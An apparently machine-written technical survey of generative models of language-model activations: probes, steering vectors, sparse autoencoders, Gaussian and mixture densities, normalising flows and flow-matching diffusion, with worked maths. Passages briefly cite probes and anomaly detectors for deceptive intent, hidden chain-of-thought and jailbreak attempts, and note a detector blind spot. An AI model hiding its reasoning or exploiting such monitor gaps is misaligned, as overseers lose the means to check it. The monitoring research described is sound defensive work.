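# Generative models of language model activations: uses for sampling, steering and anomaly detection

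## Activations and what it means to model their distribution

Activations are the long lists of numbers that make up a language model's internal states as it processes text. A generative model of activations is a statistical model that learns their distribution, meaning which internal states are usual for the language model. To build one, researchers run a large body of text through the language model, called the host model, record its activations, and train a second model on them. The host's weights stay fixed throughout. Activation models have three main proposed uses: generating internal states that the host could plausibly have had, steering the host's behaviour with less damage to its text, and flagging unusual internal states. One recent example is the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), a diffusion model that Luo, Feng and colleagues trained on one billion activations in *Learning a Generative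 Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026).

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind almost all large language models, a layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another, and a small feedforward network, or MLP, works on each position separately. Both parts take the current vector as input and add their output to it. If $h_\ell$ is the vector at some position after layer $\ell$, then

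$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell,$$

where $a_\ell$ is the contribution of attention and $m_\ell$ that of the MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through it. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, one more matrix turns it into a score for every token that might come next.

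Work on activation models mostly uses "activation" to mean a whole vector, the residual stream at one layer for one token, though the word can also refer to any single number inside a network. This vector has 2,048 numbers in Llama 1B, a small open model from Meta, and 4,096 in the larger Llama 8B. Luo and colleagues recorded activations from the middle of each model, at layer 7 of 16 in Llama 1B and layer 15 of 32 in Llama 8B, counting from zero. A web page of 2,000 tokens yields about 2,000 activations at a given layer. Each activation reflects its own token and, through attention, the tokens before it, but not those after it. The word "bank" therefore gets a different vector after a sentence about rivers than after one about loans.

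The individual entries of the vector need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, and the model would behave exactly as before. Researchers therefore look for meaningful *directions*, which are weighted combinations of all the entries. Many pieces of information also have to share the stream's few thousand dimensions. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have added to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

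### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

Three tools for working with directions were in wide use before activation models, and they are the usual points of comparison.

A linear probe is a classifier that computes $w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ has one weight for each entry of the activation $h$, and picks one of two labels depending on whether the result is high or low. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on activations whose labels they know, such as activations from true and false statements. Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* as a way to find out what can easily be read from each layer of a network. Safety researchers have since used probes for monitoring. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) lists work in which probes detect high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier and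 with less compute than classifiers that process the text. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that the host uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, urge caution about drawing conclusions from presence alone.

A steering vector is a direction $v$ that researchers add to the activation while the host is generating text, so that the output shows more of some trait:

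$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength. The standard recipe for $v$ is the difference in means. One collects texts that show the trait and texts that do not, averages the activations within each set, and subtracts:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}.$$

*Selective Steering* (2026) describes this as the most established method. Its variants differ mainly in how many examples they use and where they read the activations. Activation Addition, according to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), uses a single contrasting pair of prompts, while Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs. The sets need not be large. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) built a vector for each of 334 concepts from 48 texts with the concept and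 48 without. When $\alpha$ is large, the edited activation can end up far from any activation the host produces on real text, and the output then becomes repetitive or incoherent.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation apart. It learns a dictionary of directions, far more of them than the activation has entries, and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few. In symbols,

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}},$$

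where $f$ holds one weight per dictionary entry, most of them zero, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary directions, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Training pushes $\hat h$ towards $h$ while keeping $f$ sparse. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 768 numbers per activation, the SAEs in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) have about 32,000 entries, of which 32 are active at a time. Researchers label an entry afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most.

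All three tools assume that the important information in an activation lies along linear directions, and none of them gives the probability of an activation. For example, an SAE's decoder will turn any 32 dictionary entries into a vector, including combinations that no text would produce.

### A distribution over activations

We need a distribution to say which activations are usual. A host model, a layer and a body of text together define one, $p(h)$. To draw a sample from it, we pick a token at random from the text, run the host on everything up to that token, and record the vector $h$ at the chosen layer. The samples fill some regions of the space and leave most of it empty. Nobody has a formula for $p(h)$, but samples are easy to get because more text always supplies more of them. The definition isn't specific to English or even to language. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting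 and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) applies it to a host whose tokens are the amino acids of a protein.

The distribution $p(h)$ depends on the text used to collect the activations. Web pages and computer code produce different distributions even with the same host model and layer, so an activation may be rare under $p(h)$ only because the chosen text contains little of the kind that produces it. The distribution is also usually defined over activations at single tokens, so it leaves out how activations at neighbouring positions are related. Luo and colleagues list this as a limitation of their model.

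One can also make the distribution depend on a condition $c$, written $p(h \mid c)$. *UniSteer* (2026) uses a description in ordinary language as the condition, so that its model produces activations to match the description. In *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) the condition is the host's activations on a prompt. Some of the models there forecast a whole distribution over the average activation of the answer, before the host has generated its first token. (The answer varies because the host picks its tokens partly at random.)

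### Models with similar names

Luo and colleagues call GLP a "meta-model", but other researchers use that word for quite different things. Several of these models work with activations but produce text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) jointly train one language model to describe an activation in English and another to turn the description back into an activation. The pair recovers 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the host's activations, though the descriptions sometimes contain false details. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes what one activation holds, but it isn't trained to estimate how common that activation is.

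Given any direction in the residual stream, the maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM) of De Schamphelaere and colleagues generates text on which the host's activations align with that direction as closely as possible. Its advantage over an NLA's descriptions is that anyone can check the result by running the host on the text. But the MAEM still produces text, whereas an activation model would produce a vector.

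Other meta-models generate network weights, such as those of image classifiers or LoRAs, the small sets of extra weights that adapt a language model to a task. Each training example for such a meta-model is an entire network that must first be trained, whereas running a single document through a host produces up to a couple of thousand activations.

Diffusion language models share a family of training methods with GLP but otherwise have little in common with it. They generate text, typically by filling in masked tokens in parallel. *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (Alimaskina, Kazarian and colleagues, 2026) studies models of this kind. The diffusion model is itself the language model, so there is no separate host.

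### Densities, samples, corrections and features

A model of $p(h)$ can be useful in four ways, and success at one does not guarantee the others.

An activation model may supply a density, which measures how much probability lies around any given $h$. Anomaly detection needs this most directly, at least if "unusual" means "improbable". The model may also supply samples, which are new vectors that resemble real activations. The first of the three uses needs these. It may also move an odd activation towards the usual ones. Steering needs this because the vector $h + \alpha v$ already exists and must be repaired without losing the effect of the edit. GLP does this by adding noise to the edited activation and then removing the noise, a procedure called correction. Finally, the activation model's hidden units may be informative features of the host's activations. Luo and colleagues call these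 units meta-neurons and compare them with SAE entries as inputs to probes.

Success at one of the first two doesn't imply success at the other when the data has many dimensions, as Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) showed in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*. A model can produce convincing samples without having learned the distribution well enough to rate new cases, though people often assume otherwise. The paper is about images, but its arguments also apply to activations.

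Suppose a model stores a million real activations and generates samples by picking one at random and adding a little noise. The samples would be excellent, but the model would be nearly useless for estimating density, because it would assign a density close to zero to an ordinary new activation that lies a little way from every stored one. The model could also crudely correct an edited activation by replacing it with its nearest stored neighbour, though this might well undo the edit.

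Now take a model with an excellent density $p$ and mix it with a useless one $q$, say pure noise, so that 99 per cent of samples come from the noise. The samples are terrible. Yet the log-density of a real activation hardly moves:

$$\log\left[0.01\,p(h) + 0.99\,q(h)\right] \;\ge\; \log p(h) - \log 100,$$

and $\log 100$ is only about 4.61. Theis and colleagues note that on small colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the log-likelihoods of competing models can differ by thousands. Such an image has 3,072 numbers, which puts it between a Llama 1B activation and a Llama 8B one. The mixture might also remain good at removing noise: for any particular realistic input the good component is overwhelmingly the more probable source, and so it dominates the answer. Theis and colleagues conclude that one should test a generative model directly on the application it is for.

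There is a practical side to this as well. *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (2016) separates prescribed models, which specify a likelihood function outright, from implicit models, which specify only a procedure for generating data. A fitted Gaussian is prescribed, and computing its density takes one line of algebra. A model trained by flow matching, the method behind GLP, falls awkwardly between the two. It learns a velocity $v(x,t)$ that carries a point of random noise at time 0 to a data point at time 1. That does define a density, and Ai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models*, give the formula:

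$$\log p(h) = \log p_{\text{noise}}(x_0) - \int_0^1 \operatorname{div} v(x_t, t)\, dt.$$

Here $x_0$ is the noise point reached by following the flow backwards from $h$, and the divergence $\operatorname{div} v$ measures how fast neighbouring points spread apart along the way. The more they spread, the lower the probability density becomes.

Computing the density accurately typically takes 100 to 1,000 runs of the network for a single $h$, and the computation needed for the divergence grows at least in proportion to the number of dimensions. Most methods that cut sampling to a few steps can no longer compute the density. Ai and colleagues avoided this on image data by training the network to predict the accumulated divergence too, which reduced the computation for both sampling and density evaluation by a factor of about a hundred. For GLP, Luo and colleagues suggest using the diffusion loss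 instead, as future work. This loss is the model's error when it predicts the velocity for a noised copy of $h$. A high loss might indicate that $h$ is unusual, and measuring it doesn't require computing the integral.

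## Gaussians, mixtures and normalising flows fitted to activations

Several simpler activation models have a density that can be calculated from a formula, without approximating an integral. They differ mainly in the shapes they can represent. A single Gaussian describes one elliptical cloud of activations, a mixture of Gaussians describes many, and a normalising flow can transform a cloud into far more complicated shapes.

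### A single Gaussian

To fit a Gaussian, we average the recorded activations to get the mean $\mu$ and compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ records how the $i$th and $j$th numbers of the activation vary together. For an activation with $d$ numbers, the log-density is

$$\log p(h) = -\tfrac12 (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu) - \tfrac12 \log\det\Sigma - \tfrac d2 \log 2\pi.$$

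Only the first term depends on $h$. It equals $-\tfrac12 D(h)^2$, where

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

is the Mahalanobis distance. This is the distance from the mean, scaled by the spread of the data in each direction. A deviation of 3 counts for little in a direction where the standard deviation is 10, and for a great deal where it is 0.5. Ranking activations from the smallest $D$ to the largest is the same as ranking them from the most probable to the least. Sampling is just as easy: draw a vector $z$ of independent standard normal numbers and compute $h = \mu + Az$, where $A$ is any matrix with $AA^\top = \Sigma$.

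The inverse, $\Sigma^{-1}$, is hard to estimate from few activations. The deviations of $n$ activations from their mean span at most $n-1$ directions. In every direction orthogonal to these, the estimated variance is zero, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse and $D$ is undefined. For Llama 8B, with 4,096 numbers per activation, this happens with any sample of 4,096 activations or fewer. With somewhat more, the inverse exists but is unreliable, because the smallest estimated variances are too small, which makes ordinary new activations seem far from the mean. Web text can supply millions of activations, but an anomaly detector may have only a few hundred trusted examples to learn from.

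The usual remedy is shrinkage, which blends the estimated covariance $S$ with a matrix that has the same variance $s$ in every direction:

$$\Sigma_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,S + \lambda s I, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

For any $\lambda$ above zero, every direction has some variance. At $\lambda = 1$, the correlations disappear and $D$ is Euclidean distance up to a constant factor. The Ledoit–Wolf method estimates a good value of $\lambda$ from the data, and this value can be high even with few variables. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to six indicators of hidden reasoning with 150 rows of data, and in one setting the estimate was 0.79.

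A second remedy is to discard directions. *TrajGuard* (2026), a method for detecting attempts to get around a model's safety training, keeps only the leading principal components of the hidden states (the directions in which they vary most) and then also applies shrinkage. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) computes one of its anomaly scores using only the directions in which the trusted data varied at all. That score can't detect an activation that departs from the trusted data only in the discarded directions.

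### Two clusters and one peak

Shrinkage helps when data is scarce, but it can't make a Gaussian fit activations that aren't Gaussian. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the activations formed two round clusters of equal size, centred at $(-5, 0)$ and $(5, 0)$, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. One cluster might come from "bank" in texts about rivers and the other from "bank" in texts about loans. The overall mean is $(0,0)$. The variance is 1 vertically and $1 + 5^2 = 26$ horizontally, and 25 of that 26 comes from the gap between the clusters.

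The fitted Gaussian therefore has its peak at the midpoint, where there is almost no data. The true density is about 134,000 times as high at the centre of a cluster as at the midpoint, whereas the fitted density is 1.6 times as high at the midpoint as at the cluster centres. About 30 per cent of the Gaussian's samples land within 2 units of the vertical axis, compared with about one in 740 real activations.

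The Gaussian is also a poor detector. It gives the midpoint $D = 0$, the most normal score possible. Its inflated horizontal variance also makes outliers on the far side of a cluster look normal. The point $(9, 0)$ is four standard deviations from the nearest cluster centre, but its $D$ is only 1.77, and about a fifth of the Gaussian's own samples score higher. More data would not help, because the mean and covariance in this example are already exact.

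Some detectors transform the activations before applying the Gaussian formula. One score in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) applies a nonlinear projection before computing the Mahalanobis distance, to handle data that isn't elliptical.

Evidence from GPT-2 small suggests that matching the mean and covariance is not enough. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) computed both from 32,000 activations at an early layer and drew samples from the matching Gaussian. They then moved a real activation towards a target in up to 100 small steps and measured how far the model's final-layer activation shifted. The final layer typically changed little at first, then abruptly. On average, the steepest change came at step 41 when the target was another real activation and at step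 52 when it was a Gaussian sample.

Real activations also sat on wider plateaus than the Gaussian samples did, meaning that small changes to them had less effect on the final layer. However, the experiment covers only one early layer of a small model with ten-token prompts, and it doesn't establish that clusters are the reason for the difference.

### Mixtures of factor analysers

The obvious fix is to use several Gaussians, each with its own mean. Two are enough in the example above, but real activations would need many more. A full covariance matrix for Llama 8B's activations has about 8.4 million distinct entries, so a mixture of a thousand such Gaussians would have roughly as many parameters as Llama 8B itself.

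Factor analysis makes each Gaussian cheaper. It assumes that the entries of an activation vary together because of a few hidden factors:

$$h = \mu + Wz + \epsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal N(0, I), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, \Psi).$$

The matrix $W$ has $R$ columns, which span the directions in which activations mainly vary. The diagonal matrix $\Psi$ gives the variance of the independent noise on each entry. The covariance is then $WW^\top + \Psi$. A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) uses $K$ of these Gaussians, one for each region of activation space:

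$$p(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal N\!\left(h;\ \mu_k,\ W_k W_k^\top + \Psi\right).$$

Each region has a mean $\mu_k$, a low-dimensional subspace given by $W_k$, and a weight $\pi_k$ equal to the share of the data it accounts for. With $R = 10$, a region in Llama 8B needs about 45,000 numbers rather than 8.4 million. To draw a sample, we pick a region with probability $\pi_k$ and then draw $z$ and $\epsilon$. We can also compute the density exactly, since it is a finite sum.

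Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, trained twelve MFAs on the residual streams of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For each of two layers per model, they fitted MFAs with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, using ten factors per region. Each MFA was trained on 100 million activations from text in the Pile, a large public collection. They initialised the means with k-means clustering, then used gradient descent to adjust all the parameters to raise the likelihood of the data.

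Some of the resulting regions are narrow, such as one in Llama that contains the token "National", within which directions separate sports leagues from committees. Others are broad, such as one for film and fiction genres. Regions with related themes tend to be neighbours. Of 670 regions that a language model judged, 61 per cent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. A concept like emotion therefore spans several Gaussians.

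Shafran and colleagues then tested whether the regions help to locate a concept, which is the part of the activation that carries a particular piece of information. Researchers change that part and check whether the host's answer changes as it should. The first three tasks below concern the continent, language and country associated with a place, and the fourth concerns the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. PCA is principal component analysis, and DAS is a strong method that learns from labelled examples. The figures are percentages of correct outcomes.

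| Host and task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
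| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The MFA beats the SAE in every row, but not all of that advantage comes from using a mixture. For this test, Shafran and colleagues fitted separate, much smaller MFAs, with 25 to 250 regions, to the benchmark's own training examples, which probably gave them an advantage over SAEs trained on general text. A single factor analyser with the same number of factors also matched the MFA on the three tasks about places. The regions mattered on the multiple-choice task, where the single analyser scored only about 35 per cent on either host.

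For steering, they went back to the large MFAs and moved the host's activation part of the way towards a region's mean:

$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\mu_k, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The mean is a location, so this edit can't overshoot the way adding a steering vector can. When Shafran and colleagues instead added the means to the activation as steering vectors, the average score fell from 0.24 to 0.12.

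In the main test, the host model continued the words "I think that", and GPT-4o mini rated the continuations for fluency and how well they expressed the concept. Over 250 regions per layer, the MFAs' median combined score on Gemma was about double that of SAE directions. On Llama it was about a third higher, except at layer 8, where the MFAs did less well. The gain came from stronger expression of the concept, while fluency was slightly lower on average. Using more regions did not consistently help. Prompting and ReFT-r1, which learns steering directions from labelled examples, both did better than any MFA.

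These steering edits used only the means, but Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) also sampled points around them in *MAxBench*. For each of six concepts, such as animals or days of the week, they chose the MFA region most closely associated with the concept, sampled points from the region's subspace and blended each point into the host's activation. Their score runs from 0 to 2 and combines expression of the concept, fluency, how well the output follows the original instruction and the variety of examples in the output. On Gemma-3-1B, the MFA scored 1.40, against 0.99 for SAE directions and 1.04 for a difference in means.

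Two simpler methods did as well or better. Points scattered equally in all directions around the concept's average activation scored 1.39, so the location may have mattered more than the subspace on this host, though this baseline was much weaker on the other three. A single factor analyser scored 1.58. On days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B, the MFA fell to 0.32 while the single analyser scored 1.80. The single analyser had an advantage because it learned from sentences about the concept, whereas the MFA learned from general text and had to already contain a suitable region. Appapogu and colleagues also tuned the spread of the sampled points by hand, so their scores don't directly test whether draws from a fitted density look like real activations.

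An MFA describes each activation in compressed form and loses some detail. In Shafran and colleagues' results, an MFA with 32,000 regions had lower reconstruction error than an SAE at two of the four layers and higher error at the other two. Replacing each activation with its nearest K-means centre gave errors 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as the MFA's, so the directions within regions capture real structure.

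The more serious limit concerns activations unlike any in the training text. To assign an activation to a region, an MFA uses the probability that each region produced it:

$$r_k(h) = \frac{\pi_k\, p(h \mid k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, p(h \mid j)}.$$

These probabilities add up to 1 even when no region fits. In the two-cluster example, the model assigns the point $(30, 0)$ to the right-hand cluster with near certainty, although the point is 25 standard deviations from that cluster's centre. An anomaly detector would have to use $p(h)$ or the reconstruction error, which Shafran and colleagues note is high in such cases.

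### Normalising flows

An MFA covers a curved region with many flat patches. A normalising flow instead learns one invertible function $f$ that turns the distribution of activations into a simple base distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density:

$$\log p(h) = \log p_{\text{base}}(f(h)) + \log\left|\det J_f(h)\right|.$$

The Jacobian $J_f(h)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$ at $h$, and its determinant is the factor by which $f$ expands volume there. Where $f$ squeezes a large volume of activation space into a small volume of base space, the density is low because a small amount of probability is spread over a large volume. To generate an activation, we draw a point from the base distribution and apply $f^{-1}$.

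The single Gaussian is the simplest flow. If $f(h) = A^{-1}(h - \mu)$ with $AA^\top = \Sigma$, then the squared length of $f(h)$ is $D(h)^2$, the log-determinant is $-\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma$, and the formula reduces to the Gaussian log-density above.

A more flexible function can deal with the two clusters. The vertical coordinate already has a standard normal distribution, so we leave it alone. For the horizontal coordinate $x$, let $F(x)$ be the fraction of the data to the left of $x$, let $\Phi$ be the same function for a standard Gaussian, and set

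$$u = \Phi^{-1}(F(x)).$$

Half the data lies on each side of the midpoint, so $x = 0$ maps to $u = 0$, the peak of the base distribution. But the function is almost flat there, because it compresses the empty gap to nearly nothing. Its slope is $e^{-12.5}$, or about 0.0000037, so the log-determinant is $-12.5$ and the density at the midpoint is correctly very low. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Flexible Language Modeling in Continuous Space with Transformer-based Autoregressive Flows* that applying the same construction to one coordinate after another turns any mixture of round Gaussians into an exact flow.

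In general, computing the determinant of a $d \times d$ matrix takes on the order of $d^3$ operations, which is a heavy cost when $d$ is 4,096. Autoregressive flows avoid it by transforming each entry using only the entries before it:

$$u_i = \frac{h_i - \beta_i(h_1, \dots, h_{i-1})}{\alpha_i(h_1, \dots, h_{i-1})},$$

where a neural network computes the shift $\beta_i$ and the positive scale $\alpha_i$. The Jacobian is then triangular, and its log-determinant is just $-\sum_i \log \alpha_i$. One such layer is not very expressive, so flows stack several, often reordering the entries in between, and add up the log-determinants.

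Because a flow must be invertible, every layer must keep all $d$ dimensions, and running an autoregressive layer in reverse requires computing the entries one at a time. A continuous invertible function also can't split one connected region into two, so a flow with a Gaussian base always leaves at least a little probability between clusters.

The type of flow layer can matter a great deal when the data is clustered. Zhang and colleagues trained flows on a text representation that gives each vocabulary token its own Gaussian. On a web-text benchmark, the upper bound on perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 148 with the shift-and-scale layers described above and 22.6 with layers that represent mixtures. But the representation was part of their own language model, and a frozen language model's activations might be easier or harder to fit.

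Other researchers have applied flows to vectors inside language systems. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes fitting a flow to the sentence representations of a frozen text autoencoder, so that one can edit a sentence in the flow's Gaussian space and map the result back. *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026) uses flows to model the continuous vectors that can replace written reasoning steps. Johnston and colleagues came closest to an activation model. They trained a flow on a language model's activations, using a Laplace base distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. They used the flow to score activations, as one of many anomaly detectors, rather than to generate new ones.

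### Is a sparse autoencoder a generative model?

Shafran and colleagues call dictionary learning, the family that includes SAEs, generative in the same sense as their MFA. This is true of sparse coding, the older method from which SAEs descend. Sparse coding assumes that each data point arises in two steps: nature draws a code $z$ from a prior $p(z)$ that favours codes with few active entries, and then produces $h = Wz + \epsilon$, where the columns of $W$ are the dictionary directions and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The most probable code for a given $h$ is the one that minimises

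$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert h - Wz \rVert^2 - \log p(z).$$

If the prior is proportional to $\exp(-\lambda \sum_i |z_i|)$, the second term becomes $\lambda \sum_i |z_i|$ plus a constant, which is the sparsity penalty in many SAEs. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) interprets the SAE loss this way. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2025) derives the loss from a different generative model, in which an activation combines themes much as a document combines topics.

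But an SAE trained in the usual way doesn't provide a sensible distribution to sample codes from. It is trained to produce one good code per activation, with no test of whether codes drawn from the implied prior decode to realistic activations. Many recent SAEs don't even have a penalty to interpret as a prior. A top-$k$ SAE, for example, keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

The implied prior also fits language badly. Lubana and colleagues show that, under this prior, the codes at different tokens are independent and the expected number of active entries is about the same throughout a text. In the two language models they examined, activations became more complex as the text went on, and the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of an activation's variance.

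Giglemiani and colleagues tested whether arbitrary combinations of SAE entries behave like real activations. They took the code of a real activation and replaced each active entry with another that is active about equally often. In their stepping experiment, the steepest change for these synthetic activations came at step 50 on average, compared with 52 for Gaussian samples and 41 for real activations. When they also preserved the angles between the main entry's direction and the others, it came at step 43, though the plateaus were still less pronounced than for real activations. Both methods start from the code of a real activation, so neither can be used to sample from scratch. The improvement from preserving angles suggests that a good prior over codes would have to represent which entries occur together.

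The variational autoencoder, from *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), builds in a fixed prior over codes from the start. It encodes each input as a distribution over codes, decodes a random draw from that distribution, and uses a penalty to keep the distributions close to the prior. After training, decoding draws from the prior gives new samples. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) applied the idea to a top-$k$ SAE on a one-layer language model. The ordinary SAE reproduced 90 per cent of the variance in the activations, but the variational version reproduced at most 33 per cent.

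Removing the penalty recovered only 3.9 per cent of the loss. The main problem was random noise in the codes, which was at least 80 times as large as the differences that decide which entries rank in the top $k$. Two passes over the same activation therefore selected largely different entries.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, had more success by returning to sparse coding. In their model, BeFOND, every dictionary entry is either on or off and has its own learned probability $\pi_i$ of being on:

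$$z_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\pi_i), \qquad h \sim \mathcal N(Wz, \Sigma).$$

BeFOND is a complete generative model. To sample from it, we flip one biased coin for each entry of the code, add up the directions whose entries came up on, and add noise. Computing the exact density would require summing over every possible code, so training uses a bound on the density. BeFOND has no encoder network and finds each code by repeated updates, in which entries compete to account for the activation. This takes more computation per activation than an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE).

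On Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND with 524,000 entries scored 0.827 on a test of changing one attribute of a concept while leaving others unchanged. The best ordinary SAE trained on the same 50 million tokens scored 0.748. BeFOND needed about 6 million training tokens to match published SAEs trained on 8 billion at detecting concepts with a single entry.

These results concern the quality of the entries, not the samples. BeFOND's prior switches each entry on independently, so entries in a sample would appear with realistic frequencies but in arbitrary combinations. This resembles the weaker of the two methods that Giglemiani and colleagues tried on GPT-2, unless BeFOND's entries turn out to be much more independent of one another than an ordinary SAE's.

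## Diffusion models of activations: training, scaling and what their units encode

A diffusion model can fit a complicated distribution of activations and, unlike a normalising flow, doesn't need an invertible network or determinants in training. The main example is GLP, which Luo and colleagues trained by flow matching, which can be implemented in a few lines of code.

### Flow matching step by step

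Training starts from a recorded activation. We subtract each entry's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that every entry has mean 0 and variance 1. We call this standardised activation $h$.

Next we draw a noise vector $\epsilon$ of the same length, made of independent standard normal numbers, and a time $t$ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. We then mix the two vectors:

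$$z_t = (1-t)\,h + t\,\epsilon.$$

At $t = 0$ the mixture is the clean activation, and at $t = 1$ it is pure noise. (Time ran the other way in the density formula given earlier, as it also does in *UniSteer*, but this is only a convention.) As $t$ increases, $z_t$ travels along a straight line from $h$ to $\epsilon$ at the constant velocity $\epsilon - h$. The network $\hat u_\theta$ receives $z_t$ and $t$ and has to predict that velocity. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to reduce the mean squared error,

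$$\mathcal L(\theta) = \mathbb E_{h,\epsilon,t}\left[\tfrac1d \left\lVert \hat u_\theta(z_t, t) - (\epsilon - h) \right\rVert^2\right],$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the activation. This is the diffusion loss.

Suppose an activation has just two entries, with $h = (1.2, -0.4)$, $\epsilon = (-0.6, 0.8)$ and $t = 0.25$. Then $z_t = (0.75, -0.1)$, and the correct velocity is $(-1.8, 1.2)$. If we know this velocity, we can recover the activation exactly by subtracting 0.25 times the velocity from $z_t$, which gives $0.75 + 0.45 = 1.2$ and $-0.1 - 0.3 = -0.4$.

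The network doesn't know $h$ or $\epsilon$, and many different pairs could have produced the same $z_t$. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average over all of them, weighted by how probable each pair is:

$$u^*(z, t) = \mathbb E\left[\epsilon - h \mid z_t = z\right].$$

This average depends on the distribution of activations, so a network that predicts it well at every $z$ and $t$ has implicitly learned that distribution.

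The network needs $t$ as an input even though the velocity is constant along each line, because the best prediction for a given vector $z$ depends on $t$. At $t = 1$, $z$ is all noise and carries no information about $h$, whose mean is zero, so the best prediction is $z - 0 = z$. At $t = 0$, $z$ is the activation itself and carries no information about the noise, so the best prediction is $0 - z = -z$. *UniSteer*, which uses the same objective, also points out that its network must learn a velocity that varies with time.

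To generate a new activation, we draw pure noise $z_1$ and follow the predicted velocity backwards in small steps. Each step goes from time $t$ to an earlier time $t'$:

$$z_{t'} = z_t + \hat u_\theta(z_t, t)\,(t' - t).$$

At $t = 0$, we undo the standardisation to get a sampled activation. GLP is unconditional, so we don't specify what kind of activation it generates.

A single step from $t = 1$ to $t = 0$ would not work, because an ideal network would give $z_1 - z_1 = 0$, the average activation, whatever noise we started from. In the earlier example with two clusters, every sample would land in the empty space between them. With smaller steps, the sample moves gradually towards one cluster. After standardisation, the clusters in that example are centred at about $-0.98$ and $0.98$ on the horizontal axis. If $z_t$ has a horizontal coordinate of 0.5, the probability that it came from the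 right-hand cluster is 53 per cent at $t = 0.9$, 87 per cent at $t = 0.5$ and over 99.99 per cent at $t = 0.2$. The predicted velocity therefore moves the sample towards a point between the clusters at first, and into one of them later.

Every step takes one run of the network. Luo and colleagues used 1,000 steps when they measured the quality of GLP's samples and 20 when they corrected edited activations.

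### What the value of the loss means

Even a perfect model has a diffusion loss above zero, because $z_t$ doesn't determine $h$ and $\epsilon$. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 2, since $h$ and $\epsilon$ each contribute a variance of 1. If activations had no structure and their entries were independent standard normals, the lowest possible loss would be $\pi/2$, or about 1.57.

We can also work out the lowest possible loss for activations that follow a correlated Gaussian. Take a principal direction in which the activations have standard deviation $s$. Once $z_t$ is known, the velocity in that direction still has variance

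$$\frac{s^2}{(1-t)^2 s^2 + t^2},$$

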